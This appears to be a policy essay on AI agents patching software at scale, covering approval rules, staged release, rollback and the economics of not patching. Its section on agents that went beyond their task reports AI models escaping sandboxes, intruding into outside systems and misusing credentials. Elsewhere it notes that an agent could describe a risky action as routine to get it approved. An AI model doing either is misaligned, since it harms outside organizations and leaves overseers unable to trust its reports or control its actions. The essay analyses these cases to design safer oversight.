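An action can be automatic if somebody can easily undo it and the agent can see everything the decision depends on. It needs a person if the harm would last, or if important facts aren't on any computer, such as whether a surgeon is about to use the system. The table applies these rules to the hospital. Where each action belongs in the table is a judgment, and a photo blog could reasonably automate much more.

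| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up which servers have the faulty version | agent | it changes nothing |
| Draft a repair plan or ask for a change window | agent | a person sees it before anything happens |
| Install a signed update on a test server | agent | no patient depends on the server |
| Install it on an ordinary server that has a standby | agent, under a standing approval | the standby can take over if the update fails |
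| Block outside traffic to a service | a person, or the agent during a known attack | it is quick to undo but could cut off urgent referrals |
| Restart a system that staff are using for treatment | a person, each time | only staff know what is happening on the ward |
| Install an AI-written patch that no maintainer has accepted | a person, each time | automated tests pass many faulty patches |
| Delete data or backups | two people | nobody may be able to restore them |
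| Change the agent's own permissions or log | a person, never the agent | the agent could remove its own limits |
| Change the scanner's software | the manufacturer | the hospital has no right to approve it |

A standing approval is a decision that a person makes in advance for a class of actions. It suits repetitive work with predictable risk. It also helps in an emergency, because staff can decide beforehand that the agent may block traffic to a particular service if attackers start exploiting it. The hospital should then specify what counts as evidence of an attack. Otherwise, a false alarm like the retracted PHP claims could cut off referrals needlessly.

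Human approval is useful only when the person knows something the agent doesn't, or can be held responsible for a choice between harms. People are worse than software at comparing version numbers or checking digital signatures, so asking an engineer to confirm these checks adds delay and a false sense of safety.

Attackers won't wait for a person to decide, but if an engineer were on duty, the ten minutes needed for a decision would make little difference, since the shortest deadline in the US federal rules is three days. Most of the delay would come from requests waiting in a queue.

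### Approval fatigue

Suppose the hospital's agent handles 300 patches a month, each for 40 servers, and asks for approval before each installation. This makes 12,000 requests a month. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 400 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. A single engineer who did nothing else would have 48 seconds for each request.

People who have to approve 12,000 requests a month soon stop reading them carefully. If one request in 200 is a mistake, there are 60 mistakes a month. An attentive engineer who catches 90% of them lets six through, while a tired one who catches half lets 30 through. These rates are assumptions, but they show how requiring human approval for everything can make the hospital less safe than sending the engineer fewer requests.

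South and colleagues call the problem "consent fatigue" in their section on agents that work at high speed. Czarniak warns of burnout and alarm fatigue among engineers who have to review every alert from a language model. Czarniak's remedy is to require the agent to supply a test that reproduces the flaw. The system runs the test automatically, discards the finding if the test doesn't reproduce the flaw, and sends the remaining findings to a person for review.

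The hospital can cut its queue by approving each patch once, together with the full list of servers. This leaves 300 decisions a month, which take 50 hours at ten minutes each. If standing approvals cover 90% of the patches, 30 decisions remain, and the engineer can spend half an hour on each and finish in 15 hours. But one wrong approval now affects 40 servers instead of one, so the limit on simultaneous changes becomes much more important.

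The engineer also needs an accurate description of what will happen. An agent that writes its own request may describe the restart of a critical system as routine maintenance, either by mistake or because such requests usually get approved. Conventional software should therefore build the request from the actual command and the inventory, and show the agent's explanation separately. The hospital can check whether its engineers are still reading the requests by inserting a few that they should refuse and counting how many they approve.

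### Agents that went beyond their task

In the most serious known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking an internal cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they became "hyperfocused" on getting the test's solution and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software inside OpenAI. Nobody had given them access to Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had no authority to do so.

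Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An agent that believes a machine is simulated has little reason to ask who owns it, so the hospital needs to make sure that its test network is separate from its live one.

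Anthropic's search for these cases also shows that an organization can log an incident and still miss it because it doesn't know which logs to search. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed, from tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

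The UK AI Security Institute recorded the highest rate of such behavior. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The September reports about US government websites describe a milder case than the headlines suggested. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions by AI agents into government systems. But the Census data and the information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were public, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*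 (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to SEC systems.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department website. The department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also reported agents misusing other federal and state sites, sometimes against explicit usage policies, but couldn't clearly trace all of this activity to OpenAI. OpenAI was still reviewing the report at the time. Anyone is usually allowed to read a public page, so only the attempted hack and the policy violations are good examples of overstepping.

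A smaller case is closer to what might happen in a hospital. OpenAI had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that the model found a weakness in its sandbox and also opened a public pull request on GitHub. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then restored some access with closer monitoring. A patching agent that published an embargoed fix in this way would reveal the flaw to attackers.

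None of these cases shows how often patching agents would do such things. In the break-ins during Anthropic's and the UK institute's tests, testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. Most patching doesn't involve attacks, but an agent that confirms flaws by exploiting them does similar work, and the Replit and Slack cases arose from ordinary tasks.

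Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's incidents partly to its own security failures and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In the hospital, an agent using motivated reasoning might decide that the scanner counts as a server because it runs the same operating system. An agent told to patch every vulnerable machine by morning would be more likely to do this than one told to patch the 38 servers and report anything else.

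### Tests with a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has also measured how often models overstep when it is easy to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models.

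*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives narrower figures for how often models used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. These figures probably come from the same test. If so, recent models that got outside usually did not use what they found there.

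This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% may therefore understate what the model would do with the same opportunity in a hospital. But the testers designed every scenario to be tempting, and most real jobs offer no such opportunity.

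Even a low rate of credential misuse would produce many incidents across thousands of organizations. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each give an agent 300 jobs a month, one job in 100 exposes a credential that the agent shouldn't use, and the agent uses it in 3.1% of those cases. There would be about 93 incidents a month. Removing shared passwords like the scanner's would reduce that number without changing the model.

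O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment made a model reach outside its sandbox up to 96% less often. The measures they tested included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool to report weaknesses. The hospital's agent should likewise have a way to report that it has found a password it wasn't given, just as it needs a way to report that it can't patch a machine.

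In many of its products, Anthropic also uses an automated check called auto mode to examine agents' actions before they run. Such a check could relieve the hospital's engineer because it doesn't get tired. But it may miss the same problems as the agent, so it should be able to block an action or send it to a person, but not to allow anything outside the permission record.

There is some evidence that properly built boundaries hold. Anthropic reported in August that in evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but without compromising any system outside the sandbox. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because of uncertainty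 after the incidents.

The premise that AI can stay within its authority is therefore better supported when other software enforces the limits than when the agent has to enforce them itself. But that software can have vulnerabilities too, as OpenAI found in July. A patch wave will include fixes for sandboxes, login systems and log servers, and the hospital will have to install these as quickly as any others. An agent that can patch the software enforcing its limits can also remove those limits, so the hospital should give this work to an engineer or to a separate agent under separate control.

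## Avoiding outages: staged release and rollback

An agent that stays within its permissions can still cause an outage if its principal approved a faulty patch. The outage can do more harm than the flaw, because a faulty patch can break every machine that installs it, while attackers usually exploit a flaw at only a small share of organizations. Suppose attackers would break into 5 of 5,000 unpatched organizations this week. A patch that stops all 5,000 from working does more harm, unless a break-in is at least a thousand times as harmful as an outage.

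The harm also depends on what breaks. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a guide from Google's security research team Project Zero, compares updates that break a phone app with updates that break the phone itself. Users can replace a broken app with the next version and usually recover their data from a server, but they have to send a broken phone back for repair. A bad security update also makes people less willing to install later ones.

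According to Silvanovich, large vendors usually write an urgent patch quickly and spend most of their time testing and delivering it. Faster patch-writing by AI would therefore help them little in an emergency. Staged release and rollback are the main ways to shorten testing without risking every machine at once.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs a monitoring program, called a sensor, on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows sensors a new file describing attack techniques to look for. Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after sending it.

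CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in stages, but not these files. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new version of the sensor went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The files contained settings instead of program code, and CrowdStrike sent them out quickly to keep up with attackers.

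CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The attack descriptions had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Four earlier descriptions had worked because they, like the test cases, allowed any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. One of the descriptions released on 19 July required a particular value there, and the sensor crashed Windows by reading past the end of its list. A separate checking program had approved the file because it was written to assume 21 values.

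Four successful releases had therefore given no evidence about the field that caused the crash. An agent that skips a test because similar updates have gone well could make the same mistake.

Recovering the machines took far longer than withdrawing the update. The sensor starts early when Windows loads, so some machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Staff had to start these machines in a special recovery mode, sometimes after finding the key to an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many systems back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of Windows sensors were online again.

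CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages too. Each file goes to a small test group and then to wider groups, with a wait at each step to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to accept them.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare's outage is closer to mass remediation because it began with an attempt to protect many customers from a newly published flaw. The flaw, in the popular website-building toolkit React, let attackers run their own code on a server. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) records that the company had a filter rule against the flaw in place by 2 December.

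Cloudflare's servers hold part of each request in memory to check it. On 5 December, engineers began to raise the limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, so that the filter would protect as many customers as possible. Cloudflare (2025) writes that they made this change gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that changes every server within seconds.

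The switch was an emergency control for disabling rules that cause problems. It had worked in past incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. Doing so triggered a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older server software for years. Websites that ran on this software and used a standard set of filter rules began to return errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

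The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and everything worked again a minute later. Recovery was quick because the failing servers could still receive commands, whereas many CrowdStrike customers' machines could not.

The alerts came two minutes too late to stop the change. If Cloudflare had first tried it on a few servers and waited five minutes, most of the 28% would probably not have been affected.

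Cloudflare had suffered an outage of more than two hours on 18 November for a similar reason. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the second outage, explains that the company had long released software in stages but sent out settings changes instantly. It had begun to correct this after the November outage but hadn't finished. According to the plan, security controls also kept engineers from the tools they needed during both incidents. An organization that limits an agent's access should therefore make sure somebody can always reverse the agent's last change, and should practice doing so.

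By May 2026, most of Cloudflare's internal settings changes went out in stages and rolled back automatically if monitoring found a problem, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). If a server can't read its new settings, it now continues with the old ones where possible. But the safety program itself caused an outage on 20 February, when a change meant to replace a risky manual process with an automated one removed customers' internet addresses from the service (Cloudflare, 2026).

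CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each released program changes slowly and carefully but settings changes quickly, and both failures came from settings changes. An agent with a deadline would also tend to choose the faster process. Its permission record should therefore require staged release for every change to a live system, including a new filter rule or the removal of a test tool.

### How often patches fail

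Both companies were changing their own security products rather than installing patches, but patches fail too. Microsoft's September 2026 release included 974 security updates, according to *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* (Harper, 2026). *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists problems with remote access, virtual machines and USB audio, which led Microsoft to issue an emergency update. In November, a Windows Server update could crash a server when certain network routes expired, according to *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

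News reports can't show how common such failures are, because they rarely cover updates that work. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examined 136 publicly recorded flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of the flaws and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). They had to revise three of the 20 a second time. Half of the problems took more than 17 days to discover.

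The 18% is not an outage rate, because it may include patches that vendors revised for problems few users noticed. Shostack, one of the researchers, wrote in the mailing-list message *Microsoft and Security* that the team had not compared how serious the problems were.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, provides newer and much larger data, because its developers usually label a fix with the earlier change it repairs. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, counted how often fixes needed fixing. Every 1,000 fixes from 2018 to 2023 led to 24 further fixes within 30 days and 76 within two years. Over two years, 1,000 fixes of one or two lines led to 23 further fixes, while 1,000 fixes of 81 to 160 lines led to 351. A coordinator could therefore give longer patches a longer trial.

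These counts include both patches that left part of a flaw open and patches that broke something, and only the second kind leads to outages. Li and Paxson, whom Beale cites, separated the two and estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% caused a new problem.

AI has raised the number of fixes, and testing may not have kept up. Fixes to kernel code more than six months old tripled between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%, although developers may also test without recording it. But fixes from May to July 2026 led to only 10 to 14 further fixes per 1,000 within 30 days, about half the earlier rate. Beale suggests that the new fixes may be better, or that developers may be too busy with old code to have found the mistakes in the new fixes yet.

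### When a single organization should patch

Beattie and colleagues also built a model of when to install a patch. The chance that a patch is bad falls over time, because other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw. The model compares two costs on each day after the release:

```
patching      =  chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it
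                 + cost of installing
not patching  =  chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in
```

The administrator should patch on the first day when patching costs no more than not patching. The researchers had no reliable figures for break-ins, so they relied on their patch data instead. The risk of a bad patch fell most noticeably around 10 and 30 days after release, and they recommended patching on one of those days.

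Their rule doesn't generally find the cheapest day to patch. Suppose that a break-in costs three times as much as a bad patch, installation costs nothing, and attackers break into 1% of unpatched organizations a day. In the 2002 data, the chance of a bad patch starts at 18% and is down to about 10% after 17 days without a reported problem. If it falls steadily in between, an organization following the rule would patch on day six. Patching at once would be cheaper, because each day of waiting lowers the chance of a bad patch by only about half a percentage point and raises the chance of a break-in, which costs three times as much, by a whole point. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if the attack rate is below about 0.15% a day.

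Waiting 10 or 30 days is too long for many flaws in 2026, when some federal deadlines are three days. Beattie and colleagues noted in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. If all 5,000 organizations wait for others to find a patch's problems, nobody finds them. A staged release solves this by assigning some organizations to install the patch first.

### A release to 5,000 organizations

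Suppose 5,000 organizations need the same patch, and there is a 2% chance that it breaks every system it reaches. If they all install it on the same day, the expected number of outages is 2% of 5,000, or 100.

A coordinator could instead release the patch to 50 organizations on the first day, 450 on the second and 4,500 on the third. Assume the coordinator has a 90% chance of noticing a bad patch after each of the first two groups, and stops the release if it does.

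| What happens | Chance | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is good | 98% | 0 |
| It is bad, and the first group reveals it | 1.8% | 50 |
| It is bad, and the second group reveals it | 0.18% | 500 |
| It is bad, and nobody notices in time | 0.02% | 5,000 |

Multiplying each chance by its number of outages and adding the results gives 2.8 expected outages instead of 100. But 450 organizations stay exposed for one extra day and 4,500 for two extra days, which adds 9,450 organization-days of exposure.

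If an outage and a break-in cost the same, the two plans are equally good when the added exposure leads to as many break-ins as staging prevents outages:

```
(100 − 2.8) ÷ 9,450  ≈  0.0103, or about 1% per organization per day
```

Releasing a patch in stages is better than releasing it to everyone at once if attackers break into fewer than 1% of unpatched organizations a day, and worse if they break into more. At 1% a day, attackers would get into about a quarter of them within a month.

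Most flaws are probably well below that rate. In the November 2026 episode *Outages, Patches, and 2Shell Hell*, the hosts of the security podcast Decipher discussed a week of widely publicized flaws in Java, Nginx, Ruby and PHP. They noted that attackers were not exploiting any of them on a large scale, according to data from the monitoring company GreyNoise. But some machines face much higher rates. Beattie and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers broke into deliberately vulnerable computers on the open internet within days. If such a machine lasts five days on average, the rate is about 20% a day.

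The 1% threshold depends on several simplifications. It falls to 0.1% if either a break-in does ten times as much harm as an outage or only one patch in 500 is bad. A 2% chance that a patch breaks every system is pessimistic, since most bad patches break only some. The attack rate also changes from day to day, and may be low at first if attackers need time to build an exploit from the patch.

The calculation also ignores exposure after a halt. If the maintainers need a week to correct a bad patch, the organizations remain exposed in the meantime. This adds an average of about 620 organization-days to the staged plan and about 700 to the other plan, where all 5,000 organizations have to remove the bad patch and wait. Leaving it out therefore hardly affects the comparison.

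When the attack rate is high, shortening the gaps between stages is often better than abandoning stages. Waiting an hour between groups instead of a day reduces the added exposure to about 394 organization-days. If the shorter wait also cuts the chance of noticing a bad patch at each step from 90% to 50%, the expected number of outages rises to 28. Even then, releasing to everyone at once is better only if the attack rate exceeds 18% a day, and the hourly plan beats the daily one at any rate above about 0.3% a day.

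Crashes like CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's show up within minutes, so hour-long gaps between release stages would catch them. Gaps that short would be more likely to miss a patch that slowly corrupts data, or the Windows Server fault, which appeared only when a network route expired.

### Rollback and its limits

Staged release limits how many systems a bad update breaks, and rollback restores those systems. Before the update, the agent saves the old version and records measurements of normal operation. Afterward it watches the same measurements, and if they get worse, conventional software puts the old version back. Cloudflare makes each team write down in advance how to tell whether a release has failed and what to do if it has. A hospital might track how many referrals arrive each hour, because a server can be running normally while the referral form no longer works.

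Some companies build rollback into the software itself. Silvanovich describes how Meta put two versions of a video-calling library into the same program, with a switch that the company can set remotely. If the new version causes trouble, Meta can return users to the old one without releasing an update.

But many changes leave something that the old version can't undo.

| What has changed | Why the old version isn't enough | What to do beforehand |
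|---|---|---|
| The update converted a database | the old program may not read the new format, and restoring a backup loses everything entered since | try the conversion on a copy; choose a format that both versions can read |
| A device has new firmware, its built-in software | many devices refuse older firmware, so that attackers can't bring back a known flaw | test on a spare device |
| The owner revoked a key or certificate | other computers will go on rejecting it | install the new one and check it before revoking the old one |
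| The machine no longer starts | it can't receive the correction | keep a second copy of the system that it can start from |
| The update deleted records | the old program doesn't contain them | save the records separately |

An agent should check for these conditions before it installs anything, and get a person's approval for any change it can't reverse. It should also test the rollback. Cloudflare had never tried its emergency switch on the type of rule that caused the outage, and a hospital that has never restored a backup can't be sure that its backup works.

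Even a perfect rollback brings back the flaw. The system is then in more danger than before the release, because the patch is now public. Bundled updates make this worse. Microsoft's monthly Windows updates combine many fixes, so an owner who removes an update to restore remote access also reopens the other flaws it closed. In a handbook on secure systems, Google advises making each security change as small and independent as possible. An agent could then remove the faulty change and keep the rest.

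A corrected patch may build on the first one, so installing only the corrected patch may leave the flaw partly open. Qi and colleagues advise users to apply such patches in the order the developers released them. An agent that rolled back the first patch therefore has to keep a record that it is missing.

### Mitigation as a bridge

A mitigation can protect a system during a staged release, after a rollback or before a patch exists. If a filter rule blocks nine out of ten attacks, the staged plan for 5,000 organizations remains the better choice up to an attack rate of about 10% a day, compared with 1% without the filter. The coordinator can then wait longer between groups.

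Sometimes owners have only a mitigation. Apache fixed a critical flaw in its web server on 11 November 2026. Ten days later, users of some VMware management tools that contain the server still had only a manual workaround, according to KBY Technologies' *Apache mod_http2 CVE-2026-119618* (2026).

The safest mitigations are those tested in advance. Software makers can build in feature flags, which are switches that turn a function on or off remotely. In 2019, Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after people found that callers could listen in before anyone answered. Silvanovich points out that vendors can test a program with each switch on and off long before an emergency, so they don't have to ship untested code. Changing a switch also takes only a tiny amount of data, which reaches users much faster than a full update.

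The bluntest mitigation is to turn the system off. *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* (Cerrudo, 2026) reported that European governments took websites offline in October 2026 because of the PHP flaws. A coordinator should count such a shutdown as an outage when it compares plans, because people who need the websites lose access to them. Shutting down can still be the right choice for a site that people can do without for a day.

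A mitigation can also reveal the flaw it protects against. A filter rule has to describe what an attack looks like, and attackers may see the rule or notice what it blocks. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, a blog post about the PHP flaws, warns that releasing mitigations too early can expose a flaw, and argues that customers need control over fixes. Fastly competes with Cloudflare, which had released filter rules for the PHP flaws, so it has an interest in making this criticism. But the warning applies to any coordinator that sends a rule to thousands of organizations before the patch is out.

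### What coordination adds

Large companies already stage updates on their own machines. A hospital with 40 similar servers learns less from staging, because a patch that works on the first server will probably work on all of them, and a patch that fails there will stop something important.

A coordinator can put together a much more varied test group. Suppose a patch fails only on systems with an unusual setting, which 5% of organizations use. A random group of 50 organizations has a 92% chance of including at least one that uses it. If only 1% use the setting, the chance falls to 40%. If the organizations' agents tell the coordinator which versions and settings they have, it can do better than random selection by choosing at least one organization with each common combination.

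The coordinator can also recognize a pattern that no single organization could see. Updates sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, such as a full disk, so a hospital whose server fails can't tell whether the patch is to blame. Suppose these unrelated failures affect 1% of installations, and the coordinator stops the release when four of the first 50 organizations report a failure. It would stop a good patch about once in 600 releases, and would catch a patch that breaks a fifth of systems more than 99% of the time.

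An agent on a crashed server can't send a report, so the coordinator should treat silence after an installation as a possible failure. It should ask for reports on the service as well as the machine.

The third advantage is a common halt, a message that tells every agent to stop installing a particular version. Without one, 4,500 organizations might keep installing a patch that the first 50 already know is bad. Each organization can decide in advance whose halt its agent will obey. The halt should block new installations but leave the patch on systems where it works, because removing it would expose them to the flaw again.

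An attacker who could forge a halt would keep thousands of organizations exposed, so agents should accept only signed halts. Each halt should expire after a day or so unless the coordinator renews it and gives a reason, and a hospital under attack should be able to override it. A halt also comes too late if the patch spreads faster than the reports. Cloudflare's faulty change reached its entire network within about a minute, too fast for any message between organizations to have stopped it.

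### Who goes first

In a staged release, the first group faces the full 2% risk of a bad patch so that the others face less. But its members get the patch two days before most of the others. Which group has the lower total risk depends on the attack rate. The table adds the risk of an outage to the extra risk of a break-in while waiting for the patch.

| Group | Chance of an outage | Extra wait | Total risk at 0.1% a day | Total risk at 3% a day |
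|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 2% | none | 2% | 2% |
| Next 450 | 0.2% | 1 day | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Last 4,500 | 0.02% | 2 days | 0.2% | 6% |

Going first is a disadvantage when attacks are rare, so organizations will try to avoid it, but they may compete for it when attacks are common enough to make it an advantage. At an attack rate of 1% a day, the first and last groups each face a total risk of about 2%, while the middle group faces 1.2%. Staging stops being worthwhile for the 5,000 organizations as a whole at about that rate.

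A company can decide which of its own customers receive an update first. CrowdStrike started with its own staff and early adopters when it released new sensors. Cloudflare starts with its employees, then moves to customers who use its free service, and it updates the most critical parts of its network more slowly. Accepting the risk of a faulty update is part of what free customers give in exchange for the service. This order also limits Cloudflare's financial losses, because free customers have no fees to withhold after an outage.

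A coordinator of independent organizations can't simply assign the risk of an outage to those that pay least. A small clinic on a free plan may have no standby server and nobody on duty to fix a broken one, so the same outage would hurt it more than it would hurt a large hospital.

Taking turns at going first would be fairer. With 300 patches a month, each of the 5,000 organizations would be in the first group about three times a month. At the pessimistic failure rate of 2%, going first would cause each organization an outage about once every 17 months. Counting outages from all patches, it would have one about every six months, compared with six a month if everyone installed every patch on the same day.

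But taking strict turns doesn't account for how well each organization can cope. A coordinator could instead ask for volunteers with a standby system and staff on duty, and offer incentives such as an engineer's help during installation or paying part of the repair costs if the patch fails. It would still have to check that the volunteers were varied enough, because a patch that runs without trouble in fifty well-equipped hospitals might fail in thousands of small clinics with older computers.

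AI agents could reduce the number of live systems put at risk. Beattie and colleagues noted that an administrator can test a patch on a copy of the real system, though not cheaply. An agent could build such a copy for each clinic, install the patch there and report the result. The coordinator would then have a varied first group that no patients depend on. The copy would lack some things, such as a scanner attached to the clinic's network or a normal morning's traffic. The scanner's manufacturer should install the patch first, because it has a spare scanner and engineers who can repair it.

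## Organizations that do not patch

Some organizations will install a patch months late or never, however carefully a coordinator stages the release. There are four kinds of these organizations, and an outside scanner usually can't distinguish them.

| Kind | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | a clinic that doesn't know its booking system contains the faulty library | a notice that names the machine |
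| Unable | a town council whose only technician is busy with other repairs | labor, or an agent that does the testing |
| Unwilling | a retailer that could install the patch but prefers to spend the money elsewhere | a lower cost, or a penalty |
| Rightly waiting | a chemical plant that can't restart its control computers before the annual shutdown | a mitigation until then |

A coordinator can ask the plant why it is waiting, when it will patch and how it is blocking attacks in the meantime. If its mitigation blocked every attack, the plant would no longer be exposed, so it wouldn't be a laggard. Bitsight (2024), a company that scans organizations over the internet and rates their security, acknowledges that some of the old flaws it sees may be on systems that have to stay in place and are protected in other ways.

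Many organizations that leave flaws unpatched are unable to keep up. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research that found companies fixed only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month.

 

The workload is also growing. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Qualys data in which instances of exploited flaws on the KEV list rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The median time to close an instance stayed at nine days, but that covers only the instances that teams closed, which were a smaller share than before.

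Bad experiences with patches can make organizations unwilling to install them. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organizations patch, notes that slow or faulty patches damage the reputation of patching. An AI agent that causes an outage could therefore make a willing organization reluctant to patch.

### When not patching pays

Suppose installing a patch would cost a retailer $20,000, including testing and downtime. Without the patch, there is a 5% chance that attackers will use the flaw. A break-in would cost the retailer $300,000 and others, such as its customers and suppliers, $500,000.

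```
c = cost of patching       $20,000
p = chance of an attack    5%
L = the retailer's loss    $300,000
E = harm to others         $500,000

The retailer gains if  c < p × L          =  $15,000
Society gains if       c < p × (L + E)    =  $40,000
```

Not patching saves the retailer an average of $5,000 but costs others an average of $25,000. The choice makes sense for the retailer but leaves society $20,000 worse off on average.

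The same test shows when an organization should wait. Suppose an unplanned stop would cost the chemical plant $2 million, and a break-in before the annual shutdown has a 5% chance of doing $10 million of harm to the plant and its neighbors combined. Patching early would cost $2 million to prevent an average loss of $500,000, so the plant should wait even if its owners weigh harm to the neighbors as heavily as harm to themselves.

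If an agent cut the retailer's patching cost from $20,000 to below $15,000, a saving of just over a quarter, the retailer would choose to patch without a fine or a subsidy. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites older studies that put the cost of patching at around $1,000 per server, mostly for staff time, so $20,000 would cover about 20 servers.

Few organizations can estimate *p* this precisely, but they seem to respond to threats against themselves. Bitsight found that organizations fixed flaws known to be used in ransomware 2.5 times faster, on average, than other flaws on the KEV list. Ransomware locks the victim's own files, so *L* includes much of the damage. Ransomware also gets more publicity, which may explain some of the difference.

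### When others' patches reduce the incentive

The calculation treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but that chance can fall as other organizations patch. In the model that August and colleagues use, part of the risk to an unpatched user rises with the number of other unpatched users. This applies to worms, which are programs that spread from one vulnerable machine to the next, and to attackers who lose interest when few targets remain.

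Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% multiplied by the share of organizations that haven't patched. When half are unpatched, the chance is 5%, as in the example. If patching costs $20,000, it is worthwhile only while more than two thirds are unpatched, so about a third of organizations patch and the rest rely on them.

If agents cut the cost to $12,000, more organizations patch, but 40% stay exposed. By then the chance of an attack has fallen to 4%, so patching would save each remaining organization no more than it costs. The cost would have to fall to $1,500 to bring the unpatched share down to 5%. August and colleagues also allow for attacks that don't depend on how many others are exposed, such as targeted attacks. If that risk alone were above 4%, every organization would gain by patching at $12,000.

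### When others' patches increase the incentive

Patching can also be more worthwhile when others do it. Suppose a clinic and a laboratory trust each other's networks. Each faces the retailer's 5% risk and $300,000 loss, and an agent has cut the cost of patching to $14,000. If the laboratory doesn't patch, there is also a 10% chance that an intruder will reach the clinic through it, and the clinic's own patch can't prevent that.

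The clinic's patch is worth $15,000 if the laboratory also patches, but only $13,500 if it doesn't, because the clinic would then still suffer the loss in a tenth of cases. If patching costs $14,000, each should patch only if the other does. With 20 unpatched partners like the laboratory, the clinic's patch would be worth about $1,800.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyzes this kind of problem in general. When the parties are identical, there are often two stable outcomes: everyone invests in protection, or nobody does. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) considers parties that differ and gives conditions under which a change by some of them leads the rest to change too.

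AI agents could help here even without making patching cheaper. The clinic's agent could promise to patch tonight if the laboratory's agent promises the same, and a coordinator could collect such promises from a whole region. In their earlier working paper, Kunreuther and Heal suggest that industry associations could do this sort of coordination.

Conditional promises would do little against a worm, because each organization would still prefer the others to bear the cost. A coordinator therefore needs to know how an attack spreads. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases:

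- **Total effort:** security depends on everyone's work added together, as when each patch slows a worm.
- **Weakest link:** security depends on whoever does least, as when one exposed machine lets an intruder into a shared network.
- **Best shot:** security depends on whoever does most, as when one maintainer writes a patch that everybody can use.

In the total-effort case, a coordinator with few engineers should send them where machines take the least work to fix, but in the weakest-link case it should send them to the organization furthest behind, even if fixing the machines there takes a lot of work.

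### Fines, rebates and charging for the right to wait

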